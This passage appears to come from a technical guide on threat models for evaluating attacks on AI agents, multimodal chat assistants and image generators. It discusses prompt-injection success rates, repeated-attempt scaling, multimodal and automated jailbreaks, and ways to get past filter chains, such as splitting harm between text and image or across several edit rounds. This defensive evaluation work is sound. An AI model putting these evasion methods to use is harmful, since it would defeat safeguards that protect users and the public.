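The eight computer-use scenarios come closest to a test with images, because the agent works from screenshots. Participants placed text in sidebars, adverts and similar parts of a page. They succeeded in 3.1% of attempts, compared with 4.8% against agents that call tools through text and 2.5% against coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more vulnerable with screenshots (16.2%) than with text-based tools (8.9%).

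### Testing the formula on the Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results on a benchmark that builds on this competition. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Each attempt is one attack from this fixed collection, so the attacker doesn't learn from failures.

| Model | One attempt | Formula's prediction for 15 | Measured within 15 |
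|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |

For Sol, the formula predicts almost twice the measured rate. The measured rates for the two Claude models are also below the prediction, but the Opus 5 row is weak evidence because rounding in the 0.2% figure alone means the prediction could be anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7%.

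Sol's result would make sense if its weakness were concentrated in a few scenarios. If attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22, the average success rate would be 3.1% for one attempt and about 19% within 15 attempts. Other distributions would also fit, but the weakness can't be spread evenly. Successes were even more concentrated in Anthropic's separate tests of Opus 5 as a computer-use agent, where all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from a single one of the 14 scenarios.

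How a developer should respond to a 3.1% success rate depends on how the successes are distributed across scenarios. An even spread suggests a general weakness, which extra training or a limit on attempts might reduce. If the successes are concentrated in six scenarios, it makes sense to examine those six, where even a few attempts are dangerous because an attacker with a 14.5% chance per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding within five. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate for each scenario alongside the average.

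### Why two system cards disagree about one model

In September, OpenAI reported results on a larger version of the benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse there.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,130, labelled first quarter of 2026 | 1,810, from the first and second quarters |
| Safeguards | None added for Claude; other models tested through public services, which may include some | Enabled for GPT-6 Astra |
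| GPT-5.6 Sol, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| The company's new model, within 15 | Opus 5: 2.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

The newer attacks are the most likely reason for the gap. If the larger collection contains the smaller one, and each part counts in proportion to its number of attacks, a success rate of about 39% on the new part would explain the whole gap. The mix of scenarios may also have changed. Sol may have had different safeguards in the two tests, and OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Different settings for how long the model reasons before acting could also contribute.

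The 2.0% and 8.5% results therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. Scaling Astra's result by the ratio of Sol's two results gives about 6%, but this assumes that the new attacks affect Astra and Sol equally. A proper comparison would run Opus 5 and Astra on the same attacks and specify their safeguards.

### A steeper curve from an earlier model

The earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a single-attempt figure can leave out. Anthropic tested the model as a computer-use agent against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks, and gave Shade 200 attempts per scenario. These are the results with extended reasoning switched on.

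| Protection | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Model with classifiers that detect injections | 9.7% | 57.1% |

If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable, both figures in the last column would be nearly 100%. They correspond to 11 and 8 of the 14 scenarios, so some scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate for one attempt by 46%, but the rate within 200 attempts by only 27%. Reporting only the first comparison would have made the classifiers look much more effective than they were against a persistent attacker.

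The strength of the attacker mattered even more than the number of attempts. Without extended reasoning, an older version of the attacker succeeded on 0.29% of single attempts and in 7.1% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The stronger version reached 20.0% and 85.7%, so it succeeded more often with one attempt than the older version did with 200. A large *k* therefore doesn't make up for a weak attack. Anthropic adds that the agent could always find the injection in this simplified setting, and that real success rates would probably be lower.

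### Choosing k from the deployment

For a jailbreak, the evaluator can estimate the number of attempts, *k*, from the product's own limits. Suppose the marketplace's app allows 60 messages a day per account and an attempt takes six, so each account allows ten attempts a day. If the company usually suspends an attacker after three days, and one person can open five accounts, *k* is 150. The time to suspension is the weakest part of this estimate. He et al. point out that companies respond to repeated attacks with warnings, restrictions and suspension, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, but neither fact establishes how many attempts an attacker gets before a particular company reacts. Until the marketplace has measured that, the evaluator should leave suspension out and use the message cap over the whole period that the claim covers, such as 900 attempts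 per account over 90 days.

Some attackers need few attempts on the live system because they develop their attacks elsewhere. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 dialogues that had worked on the open model gpt-oss and sent them unchanged to closed models. The dialogues succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5 and 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7. The limit *k* should therefore apply only to attempts on the deployed system, and the tester should send the most promising attacks first. If attackers can download the whole system, there is no reason to limit attempts.

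For an indirect prompt injection, the number of versions the attacker can post is separate from the number of times agents read them. A seller who can't see buyers' conversations may learn from only a few tries, perhaps one for each change to the page. If the seller also has a buyer's account, tests made there count as attempts with full feedback and are subject to the limits on buyers. In the listing check, *k* is the number of times a seller may resubmit a photo.

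Once the page is online, the harm depends on how many agents read it. If *n* agents read it and each has an average probability *p* of obeying, the expected number of victims is *np*, even if the outcomes are not independent. A thousand readings at 0.2% give two victims on average. But if that 0.2% is an average over 28 scenarios and every success comes from one of them, the rate in that scenario is 5.6%. If the page matches that scenario, the same thousand readings would give 56 victims on average.

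Because several of these numbers are guesses, reporting the success rate at 1, 10 and *k* attempts is better than reporting it at *k* alone, as is continuing well past *k* if the budget allows. If the attacker succeeds in 5% of scenarios within 150 attempts but in 40% within 1,000, the defence depends on the message cap. The claim should then include that cap, and the company should repeat the test before raising the cap.

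## Chat assistants that accept images

Like many products, the marketplace assistant reads text and images and answers in text. Two kinds of attacker threaten it, and each needs a separate threat model.

The main attacker is the user. Someone who wants forbidden advice writes the question and chooses the image, so they can design them together. The image can look like anything, and the user can adapt the attack over many turns or start a new conversation.

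The user can also leave the image out. Let *s*(*t*, *v*) be the probability that text *t* and image *v* together obtain a forbidden answer, with ∅ standing for no image. Then

$$\max_{t,v}s(t,v)\ \ge\ \max_t s(t,\varnothing)$$

because sending no image is one of the attacker's options on the left. Adding image input to an assistant, with everything else unchanged, therefore can't make it safer against its users. A jailbreak that works with text alone still works, so text-only studies are relevant here even though they can't show what images add.

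The second attacker is a third party whose image an innocent user uploads, like the dishonest seller in the earlier examples. This attacker controls one image, doesn't know what the user will ask, and usually gets no feedback.

### Harm split between text and image

Suppose the marketplace bans the sale of prescription medicines, and a user uploads a photo of a box of tablets with the words "Write an advert for this". The combination breaks the rule, although the photo and the text are each harmless alone. People often upload such photos to ask how to store their medicine, and most users who type that text are selling something like a bicycle or a sofa.

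| | Photo of a bicycle | Photo of prescription tablets |
|---|---|---|
| "Write an advert for this" | Allowed | Forbidden |
| "How should I store this?" | Allowed | Allowed |

Suppose one filter checks the text, another checks the image, and the assistant answers if both approve. The text filter has to allow "Write an advert for this" because people use the same request for ordinary products such as bicycles. The image of the tablets also has to be allowed, since a user might be asking how to store them. The forbidden pair therefore passes both filters. Training either filter on more data doesn't help, because neither receives both the text and the image.

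Google's ShieldGemma 2, a filter of this kind, classifies images under three policies, covering sexual, dangerous and violent content, without using the user's question. Such a filter can stop images that are unacceptable whatever the question, but it can't replace one that analyses the text and image together. For ChatGPT's image generator, OpenAI uses a multimodal monitor that checks all text and image input as well as the finished image.

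A filter on the assistant's answer would catch the advert, because the advert has to mention the tablets. It may miss a short answer that depends on an image. If a user uploads a photo of several objects and asks which one would best serve some harmful purpose, the answer might be "the second from the left", which looks harmless to anyone who can't see the photo. An output filter therefore needs the conversation and its images as well as the answer. The user can also send the photo in the first turn and the question in the fifth, so a filter that reads only the latest message could miss the harm too.

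Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tested five assistants on SIUO, a set of 167 such pairs. The assistants replied safely to between 87.4% and 98.2% of them. They did worse on MIS, a set of 510 prompts in which the harm comes only from combining several images, replying safely to between 65.1% and 90.2%. Ma and colleagues conclude that models handle harmful combinations of text and image comparatively well.

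That conclusion depends on the judge. The team scored replies with Qwen3Guard, a guard model that reads only text, so it could easily have rated an answer like "the second from the left" as safe. The earlier advice to keep the photo from the judge doesn't work for split harm. A tester can instead give the judge a human-written description of the photo, which supplies the missing context without the altered pixels.

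### Optimised images since 2023

Two papers from 2023 made adversarial images a standard way to attack assistants trained to refuse harmful requests. *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) attacked open models, including LLaVA, with full access to their parameters. The attack started from random noise, could change the pixels without limit, and reliably made the models write toxic text. The text attacks of the time often failed against similar models, but they also failed in cases where the researchers had found a working input by brute force, so their failure was not evidence that the models were safe.

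*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) optimised a single image to make a model more likely to write a few dozen harmful sentences. The same image made the model comply with many other harmful requests. The researchers tried several perturbation budgets and also removed the budget.

Unconstrained images were the right choice for an attacker who is the user. White-box access is harder to justify for a closed product, and later tests mostly measured whether images made with such access transfer to other models. Transfer was almost absent in 2024 but has improved since (see the section on access levels). Ma and colleagues used fixed collections of attacks because optimising images against the models they tested is very slow and unstable.

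### Fixed image attacks on five assistants

The three collections contain 8,138 prompts. MM-SafetyBench uses misleading or manipulated pictures, JailbreakV-28K adapts jailbreaks written for text-only models, and VLJailbreakBench contains text-image pairs that multimodal models refined through adversarial dialogue. The table gives the percentage of safe replies. The last column gives the average for four other sets, including SIUO and MIS, which contain harmful requests but no jailbreaks.

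| Model | MM-SafetyBench (2023) | JailbreakV-28K (2024) | VLJailbreakBench (2025) | Average under attack | Average without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 89.9 | 86.2 | 60.6 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 74.3 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 82.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 85.3 | 76.0 | 45.7 | 68.3 | 68.0 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 78.8 | 55.6 | 41.7 | 58.7 | 72.0 |

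Every model except GPT-5.2 scored lower on each newer collection. The drop on VLJailbreakBench is partly because the team used its hard subset. But developers have also had longer to train against the older attacks, so a good score on a 2023 collection is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker in 2026.

GPT-5.2 did better under attack than without it. This suggests that these particular jailbreaks were no challenge for it, but not that jailbreaks make it safer, since the underlying requests differ. Ma and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect strong safety even against attacks that query the model and adapt, but their text-only results count against this. They applied 30 jailbreaks to each of 100 harmful requests, and at least one jailbreak succeeded on 94 of the requests to GPT-5.2. Qwen3Guard classified only 54% of its replies in that test as safe, compared with 97% of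 its replies to image attacks.

The difference probably comes from the attacks. The 30 text jailbreaks included some that were planned over several turns and adjusted to the model's replies, and Ma and colleagues found that these remained effective while fixed templates had limited success. The image collections contain only fixed prompts. A user whose image prompts fail can switch to a text jailbreak, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how safe GPT-5.2 is against its users.

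Under one text attack, Grok 4.1 Fast's replies were safe 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese, so a threat model for a public assistant should let the attacker write in any language, including in text inside the image.

### An automated attack on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a larger text-only test on three Anthropic models. The attacker had black-box access through an API and used an open model with its safety training removed to write the prompts. The test covered 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

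| Attack | Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Searches a tree of prompts, guided by the replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | Rewrites the prompt after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | Not run |
| PAP | Makes one persuasive reframing, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| H4RM3L | Applies fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

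The rates are per attempt, but what counts as an attempt differs between rows. One TAP attempt is a whole search, which can use up to 24 prompts if it starts from a single prompt. H4RM3L made six separate attempts at each request, so its 80 successes against Opus 4.8 cover at most 1.0% of requests, still far below TAP's rate. Franco found that adaptive attacks usually succeeded within one or two refinements, so a limit of a few messages per conversation would have stopped few of them.

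The two studies don't show that Claude is safer than GPT-5.2, even though these percentages look much better than those of Ma and colleagues, because the studies count successful attacks differently. Ma and colleagues count GPT-5.2 as failing on 94 requests because at least one of 30 attacks worked on each, as scored by that attack's own judge. Franco reports each attack separately and uses a strict panel. Both studies find that adaptive attacks beat fixed ones, so an evaluation of image input that uses only fixed prompts leaves out the stronger attacks.

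On TAP and PAP combined, attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% against the older Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released alongside Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its behaviour, so results obtained through an API may not match those in the app. A threat model should therefore specify both the model version and the system prompt, and the evaluator should repeat the test even after a minor update.

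### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported three tests of GPT-6 Astra that concern a malicious user. The tests differ in how much the attacker can do, and OpenAI describes only the one with the weakest attacker as using images.

| Test | Attacker | Images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | None; a fixed set of forbidden requests | Yes, combined with text | Share of safe replies |
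| Static jailbreaks | Fixed prompts written by attacker models | None mentioned | Share of attacks refused |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Reads the replies and changes strategy | None mentioned | Worst result in *n* attempts |

OpenAI introduced the image test with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Astra generally did better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results show how Astra responds to people who openly ask for something forbidden and attach a picture. The test does not cover jailbreaks, because nobody tried to disguise the requests or revise them after a refusal.

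The static jailbreaks cover biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI had trained Astra on attacks by automated attackers, so Astra might refuse prompts from the same attackers only because it recognises their style. Half of the prompts therefore came from a held-out attacker, one that had produced no training data. This design is worth copying, but testers should report the two halves separately, because an overall refusal rate of 95% could mean 100% on the familiar attacker and 90% on the held-out one.

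The comparison with older models is less informative, because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that low scores for those models are expected. Astra may therefore lead partly because nobody had tuned the prompts against it.

The multi-turn test avoids this problem because its attackers respond to whichever model they face. These attackers were also held out from training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the ones used in it. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if all *n* fail, which is much stricter than averaging over single attempts. Astra improved on earlier models on this test too.

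Between them, these tests include most of what an evaluator needs to model a malicious user, but none lets adaptive attackers control the images. Attackers with that control could move a refused phrase into a picture, split a request between two photos, or send a photo early in the conversation and refer to it later.

### Testing with and without the filters

OpenAI deliberately ran its jailbreak tests without the safeguards used in production, such as classifiers that screen conversations, to measure the model alone. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT users would succeed, which is probably less often than in the tests.

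It is hard to estimate how much an output filter reduces an attacker's success rate. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, leaving 8.5% that it did not refuse. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful answers in an ordinary test. If the model and the filter failed independently, the attacker would succeed on 10% of that 8.5%, or 0.85% of all requests. But asking for the answer in a disguised form may get past both layers, and in the worst case the filter catches nothing and the rate stays at 8.5%. Measuring the actual rate requires testing the complete system with attacks tuned against both layers.

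Where possible, an evaluator should test the system both with and without its filters. The test without filters shows how much protection remains if an attacker gets past them, and the test with filters supports claims about the product. The test with filters should also include harmless requests, since a filter can fail by blocking them, as happened with the altered pet photos in the section on harms.

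### Newer models and video

All of these results are for models that now have successors. OpenAI's card covers GPT-6 Astra, with appendices on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces improvements in vision. Better vision may help a model understand a dangerous scene, but it may also let the model read small or distorted writing that an older model would have missed. Old scores could therefore overstate or understate how well the newer models resist image attacks.

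Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 2026. The company's earlier *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports automated safety test results as changes in score, and notes that they don't come from human evaluation or red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the model). Such changes can show progress between versions, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

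None of the tests in this section used video. The closest evidence is the multi-image set MIS, on which all five assistants gave fewer safe replies than on SIUO. A video can split harm between frames in the same way, or between the picture and the soundtrack. Many systems process only some of the frames, so a tester should send the video through the app's own sampling. Otherwise, the attack may be on a frame that the model never receives, which would not test the defence.

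### Choosing values for the two attackers

The threat model needs no perturbation budget for the user, who may send as many images per turn as the app accepts. The list of forbidden requests should include some whose harmful content is split between text and image. A tester can write these by taking an ordinary forbidden request and replacing its key noun with a photo.

The success criterion should ignore disclaimers, because an attacker can still get the requested content when the model adds one. In Ma and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3 Pro first refused a request but later supplied the content, and Qwen3-VL put a warning before step-by-step instructions.

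The third-party attacker needs tighter limits on the image and looser ones on preparation. The image must pass for a normal photo of its kind. Like the seller with a buyer's account, the attacker can practise in advance, but they can't revise the image once the victim has uploaded it. The image usually stays in the conversation, so the tester should continue for several turns after the upload. The five turns and ten questions in the table are judgements, and ten is also the number of realistic requests per image that Shi and colleagues used to test false alarms.

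Even without tools, the assistant can harm the user by giving a false description of the image, showing a link the attacker chose, or refusing to help. The threat model for an assistant that can send messages or make purchases also needs the entries for autonomous agents.

| Field | Malicious user | Third party with one image |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker position | Registered user; several accounts if they are easy to open | Maker of an image that an innocent user uploads |
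| Goal | A useful answer to any request on a fixed list, including requests with split harm | A false answer, a chosen link or a refusal |
| Input limits | Any text in any language; any images the app accepts, at any turn; no budget | One image that looks normal for its setting; visible writing allowed; no control over the user's text |
| Knowledge | Full description of the defence; white-box access to public components; black-box access to the rest, plus transfer attacks | The same, but no knowledge of the user's question or earlier messages |
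| Computing power | Unlimited; report what successful attacks used | Unlimited; report what successful attacks used |
| Interaction length | The app's maximum number of turns, with retries if it allows them; results at 1, 10 and *k* attempts, with *k* from the message cap | Practice on the attacker's own accounts up to the message cap; then one fixed image, no feedback, ten unseen questions and five further turns after each |
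| Success criterion | The whole conversation gives real help, whatever disclaimers it contains; the judge knows what the images show | The user receives the false answer, link or refusal; report rates by image and by image-and-question pair |

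## Image generators

Suppose the marketplace adds a tool that makes pictures for listings from a seller's description, or edits photos the seller uploads. The harm is now in the tool's output, which could be a sexual or violent image, a fake photo of a real person, or a photo of a bicycle frame with the crack edited out.

The attacker is almost always the user, who writes the request and receives the result. A third party can usually attack only through something the user submits, such as a photo to edit.

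### Testing the chain and testing its links

Commercial generators are protected by several defences. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a system in which a language model checks each request against policy before the image model receives it. The multimodal monitor mentioned in the previous section then checks the inputs and the finished image. In a chat app, the chat model may also rewrite the request, so the attacker's exact words may never reach the generator. Developers can also alter the generator's weights so that it cannot draw certain things.

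Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write such a chain as a function. Let *F*(*x*) = 1 if the prompt filter rejects prompt *x*, let *G*(*x*) be the picture, and let *H* = 1 if the output classifier rejects that picture. The user receives

$$T(x)=\begin{cases}G(x) & \text{if } F(x)=0 \text{ and } H(G(x))=0\\ \bot & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ⊥ is a blocked response. The attacker's chance of success is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

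$$P(\text{success})=P(F=0)\cdot P(G\text{ harmful}\mid F=0)\cdot P(H=0\mid F=0,\,G\text{ harmful})$$

Testing one defence alone usually gives a different miss rate from the one needed when multiplying rates to estimate how often an attack gets past every defence. Running the output classifier on a standard collection of harmful pictures measures how often it misses those pictures. The estimate requires its miss rate on pictures from prompts that have already got past the filter, and these may look quite different.

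Li and colleagues measured the first two factors. They ran 150 unsafe prompts, 120 of them sexual, through combinations of two prompt filters and three open generators. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-2 as an online service. The table gives the share of prompts that got past the filter and the share that led to an unsafe picture. An attack counted as successful if MHSC, an image classifier, flagged at least one of four pictures.

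| Attack | How the attacker builds the prompt | Past ShieldGemma | Unsafe picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Past GPT-image-2's moderation | Unsafe picture from GPT-image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA (2023) | Rewriting by a language model | 59% | 17% | 93% | 2% |
| SneakyPrompt (2024) | Repeated queries to the target | 33% | 6% | 82% | 11% |
| MMA-Diffusion (2024) | Gradients, which need a model's internals | 32% | 13% | 100% | 13% |
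| PGJ (2025) | Rewriting, no queries | 37% | 19% | 78% | 20% |
| FGD-Jail (2026) | Search against public filters, no queries | 49% | 25% | 93% | 27% |

Measuring only how many prompts pass a filter can overstate the danger of an attack. DACA's prompts passed ShieldGemma more often than those of any other attack tested, but only about 29% of the ones that passed produced an unsafe picture, compared with 51% for FGD-Jail, the attack Li and colleagues developed. They explain that prompts like DACA's lose the visual meaning the generator needs. GPT-image-2's moderation accepted every MMA-Diffusion prompt, but few of those prompts produced an image it should have blocked.

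The choice of generator also affects how often an attack succeeds. MMA-Diffusion's prompts got past ShieldGemma equally often in all three pipelines, but 31% produced an unsafe picture on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only 13% on version 3.5, probably because the prompts were fitted to a model similar to version 1.5.

These open pipelines had no output classifier, so the experiment did not measure the third factor. Adding MHSC as that classifier would have cut every success rate to zero, because MHSC was also the judge and would have blocked every image it would otherwise have counted as a success. The judge should therefore be a person or a model that is not used as a filter in the pipeline.

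### OpenAI's end-to-end test

The September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports tests of the whole chain. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and sorted the outcomes into three groups. The results below are percentages for Sunburst, the more precise of the two models.

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
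| Sexual content | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |

The faster model, Flare, showed an unsafe picture for 1.41% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, Images 2.0. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The low rates have different causes. The filters blocked almost all the sexual content, while most of the prompts for wrongdoing produced harmless pictures. The chain let through more than a fifth of the remaining 13%, compared with about 0.6% for sexual content. An attacker who found prompts that reliably produced pictures of wrongdoing might therefore succeed much more often than 2.86% of the time.

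The zero for extremism is weak evidence. The percentages in that row fit a set of only 39 prompts, and seeing no failures in a set that small is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

This evaluation tests the right system but assumes a weak attacker, since the prompts were fixed and nobody revised them after a refusal. The card reports no test with repeated attempts or a series of edits. The results also cover only one version. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November and lists a separate system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page.

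In a chat app, an image generator's version depends on both the chat model and the image model. *PC²* (2026), a study of politically controversial images, tested ChatGPT through GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all passed requests to the same image model, gpt-image-1. By the time the paper appeared, some of those interfaces were no longer available and OpenAI had replaced the image model. An evaluator should record both models and the date.

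### Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5

Ma and colleagues, whose tests of chat assistants appear in the previous section, also attacked two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. They used 100 prompts per category from PGJ and 100 from GenBreak, a newer attack designed to get past filters and still produce toxic pictures. They sent each prompt once through the API. The table gives the percentage of requests that returned a harmful picture.

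| Category | Nano Banana Pro, PGJ | Nano Banana Pro, GenBreak | Seedream 4.5, PGJ | Seedream 4.5, GenBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 3 | 25 | 4 | 12 |
| Violence and gore | 2 | 25 | 16 | 19 |
| Hate | 4 | 33 | 23 | 84 |

On Nano Banana Pro, a tester with only PGJ would have reported an average of 3% instead of 28%.

On Ma and colleagues' leaderboard, Nano Banana Pro has a worst-case safe rate of 54%, against 20% for Seedream. However, only a harmless picture counts as safe, so a refusal lowers the score, and Seedream refused more than half of the GenBreak prompts for nudity and violence. An attacker wants harmful pictures, and the average rate of producing them is 27.7% for Nano Banana Pro and 38.3% for Seedream. Under GenBreak, Seedream did better than Nano Banana Pro in two of the three categories, and its higher average comes entirely from hateful images.

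The team also ran 315 undisguised toxic prompts, this time counting refusals as safe. The paper's text reports safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream, but its leaderboard lists 60% and 48%. On violent prompts, the unsafe rate exceeded 69%, compared with 25% under attack. A good attacker can always ask openly, so the option to disguise a request can't lower their success rate. The gap must therefore come from the different prompts and judges, and neither figure is a firm estimate of how often the generators produce violent pictures.

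### Why the picture must match the request

In the attack test, a language model scored each picture for toxicity and counted any score above 0.5 as a success. It did not check whether the picture matched the attacker's request. Suppose someone wants a fake photo of a named politician taking a bribe, and the generator produces two strangers in a fist fight. A toxicity judge may count this as a success, although the attacker got nothing useful. If the generator instead produces the politician shaking hands, a judge that checks only whether the picture resembles the request may count that as a success too.

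Success therefore requires that the same picture be harmful and show what the attacker wanted. Two separate averages aren't enough. If a share *a* of pictures is harmful and a share *b* matches the request, the share that does both can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\ \le\ P(\text{both})\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

If *a* and *b* are both 60%, the true success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Li and colleagues report the two properties separately and measure the match with a similarity score. On one pipeline, U3-Attack had the highest similarity score of the six attacks tested (0.312) but produced unsafe pictures for only 11% of prompts.

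The classifier used to judge whether images are harmful also needs checking. On GPT-image-2, SneakyPrompt's success rate was 11% when measured with MHSC and 33% when measured with Q16. These percentages fit a sample of 45 prompts, in which case the two counts differ by ten. That gap is larger than the gap between most pairs of attacks. For a sample this small, people should label the images.

A generator may also fail to draw something because it never learned to. *PC²* found that Midjourney and Nano Banana did not support a large share of the political figures in its requests. The attack fails in such cases, but not because of the filter, so the evaluator should leave those requests out when comparing filters.

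Testing whether image generators will draw harmful text requires a separate set of requests and a separate judge. *An Inscriptive Jailbreak Attack on Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested seven generators on pictures whose harm lies in the text drawn inside them. On one set of requests, asking directly worked 24% to 34% of the time, SneakyPrompt 28% to 38%, and the paper's new attack 42% to 82%. SneakyPrompt was designed to obtain forbidden scenes, so its poor result here does not show that the generators are well defended. A judge trained to recognise nudity and blood would probably miss these pictures, because a page of harmful instructions looks like any other page of text.

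### Repeated sampling behind an API

An API attacker sees only pictures and refusals, and usually pays for each picture. Simple attacks can work. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt, which need no technical skill, reliably got restricted pictures out of several leading systems. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (June 2026) relayed a BBC report that a British security startup had done much the same with ChatGPT.

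Image generators start from random noise, so sending the same prompt twice normally gives two different pictures. Because an attacker can retry the same prompt, the threat model should include the number of pictures as well as the number of prompts. Averaged over Li and colleagues' six pipelines, FGD-Jail succeeded on 23.6% of prompts with one picture per prompt and 29.2% with four. If all prompts had been equally likely to work, the success rate with four pictures would have been about 66%. On these open generators, success depended mostly on the prompt and much less on the random noise.

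Random variation between samples seems to matter more on GPT-image-2. U3-Attack produced no unsafe images with one sample per prompt, but succeeded on 18% of prompts with four samples each. A tester who generated one image per prompt would have concluded that the attack was ineffective.

Cost only loosely limits how many images an attacker can generate. If an image costs ten cents, generating 100 for each of 150 prompts costs $1,500, which many attackers could afford. OpenAI suspends some accounts when it detects patterns of misuse involving biological risks, but as with chat assistants, the evaluator should leave suspension out of the threat model until someone has measured it.

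The evaluator should also check whether an attacker can distinguish between refusals. If the prompt filter refuses immediately but the output classifier refuses only after the image has been generated, the attacker can infer from the delay which one blocked the request.

### Editing in steps

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) advertises more control over "editing rounds" and says that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. An attacker can split a forbidden edit across several of these rounds. For example, a dishonest seller uploads a photo of a cracked bicycle frame and asks the tool to tidy the background, then to even out the paint, then to remove a thin dark line, which is the crack. The final photo shows an undamaged frame, but honest sellers often make requests like each of these.

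Let *x*₀ be the uploaded photo and *x*ⱼ the picture after edit *j*. For any distance *D* that obeys the triangle inequality, *k* edits satisfy

$$D(x_0,x_k)\ \le\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}D(x_{j-1},x_j)$$

Ten small edits can thus add up to a change ten times as large as any one of them. A filter that compares each picture only with the previous one may never detect anything suspicious, because the harm lies in the difference between the first picture and the last. The seller can also download the picture halfway through the edits and upload it in a new session, so the filter no longer has the original.

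Neither OpenAI's system card nor Ma and colleagues' report includes a test of this kind. An evaluator can build one by taking edits that the system refuses when asked directly, splitting each into several requests, and running the sequence both within one session and across two. The comparison with the direct request matters because splitting an edit that the system would have made anyway does not show that the filter was evaded.

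### Reference images as a second input

The image API described in OpenAI's *Image generation* guide can create a picture from text or edit an existing one. When editing, an attacker controls both the text and the picture, and can move the request from one to the other. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) studies an attacker who, without access to the model's parameters, turns a harmless picture and a forbidden instruction into a single adversarial picture that carries the instruction. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) describes a related jailbreak that splits the editing intent between text and image. A prompt filter that checks only the typed text offers little protection against either attack.

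One of the forbidden instructions in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* is to remove a copyright watermark. The result is an ordinary picture without a watermark, so no classifier given only that picture can detect the violation. For edits, the judge and the output filter both need the original image and the request.

Reference images also get round any defence that relies on what the generator has learned. A model that wasn't trained on images of a private person can't draw them from a name, but it may be able to copy their face from an uploaded photo. OpenAI warns in its system card that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could make fake pictures of real people more convincing. Test requests should therefore include photos of people who have consented to the test and are unlikely to appear in the model's training data.

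### Open weights and concept removal

An attacker who downloads a generator's weights can delete the prompt filter and the output classifier, compute gradients, and generate as many images as their hardware allows. Only changes to the weights can count as a defence against this attacker.

The main candidate defence is concept removal, or concept erasure, which is meant to stop a model from generating particular content, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. *TEA* (2026) divides the methods into those that retrain the model and those that need no training. For open weights, the more relevant distinction is whether a method changes the weights. Some training-free methods rewrite them with a formula, so the change stays in the downloaded file. Others steer the model during image generation, and an attacker can disable them by removing some code.

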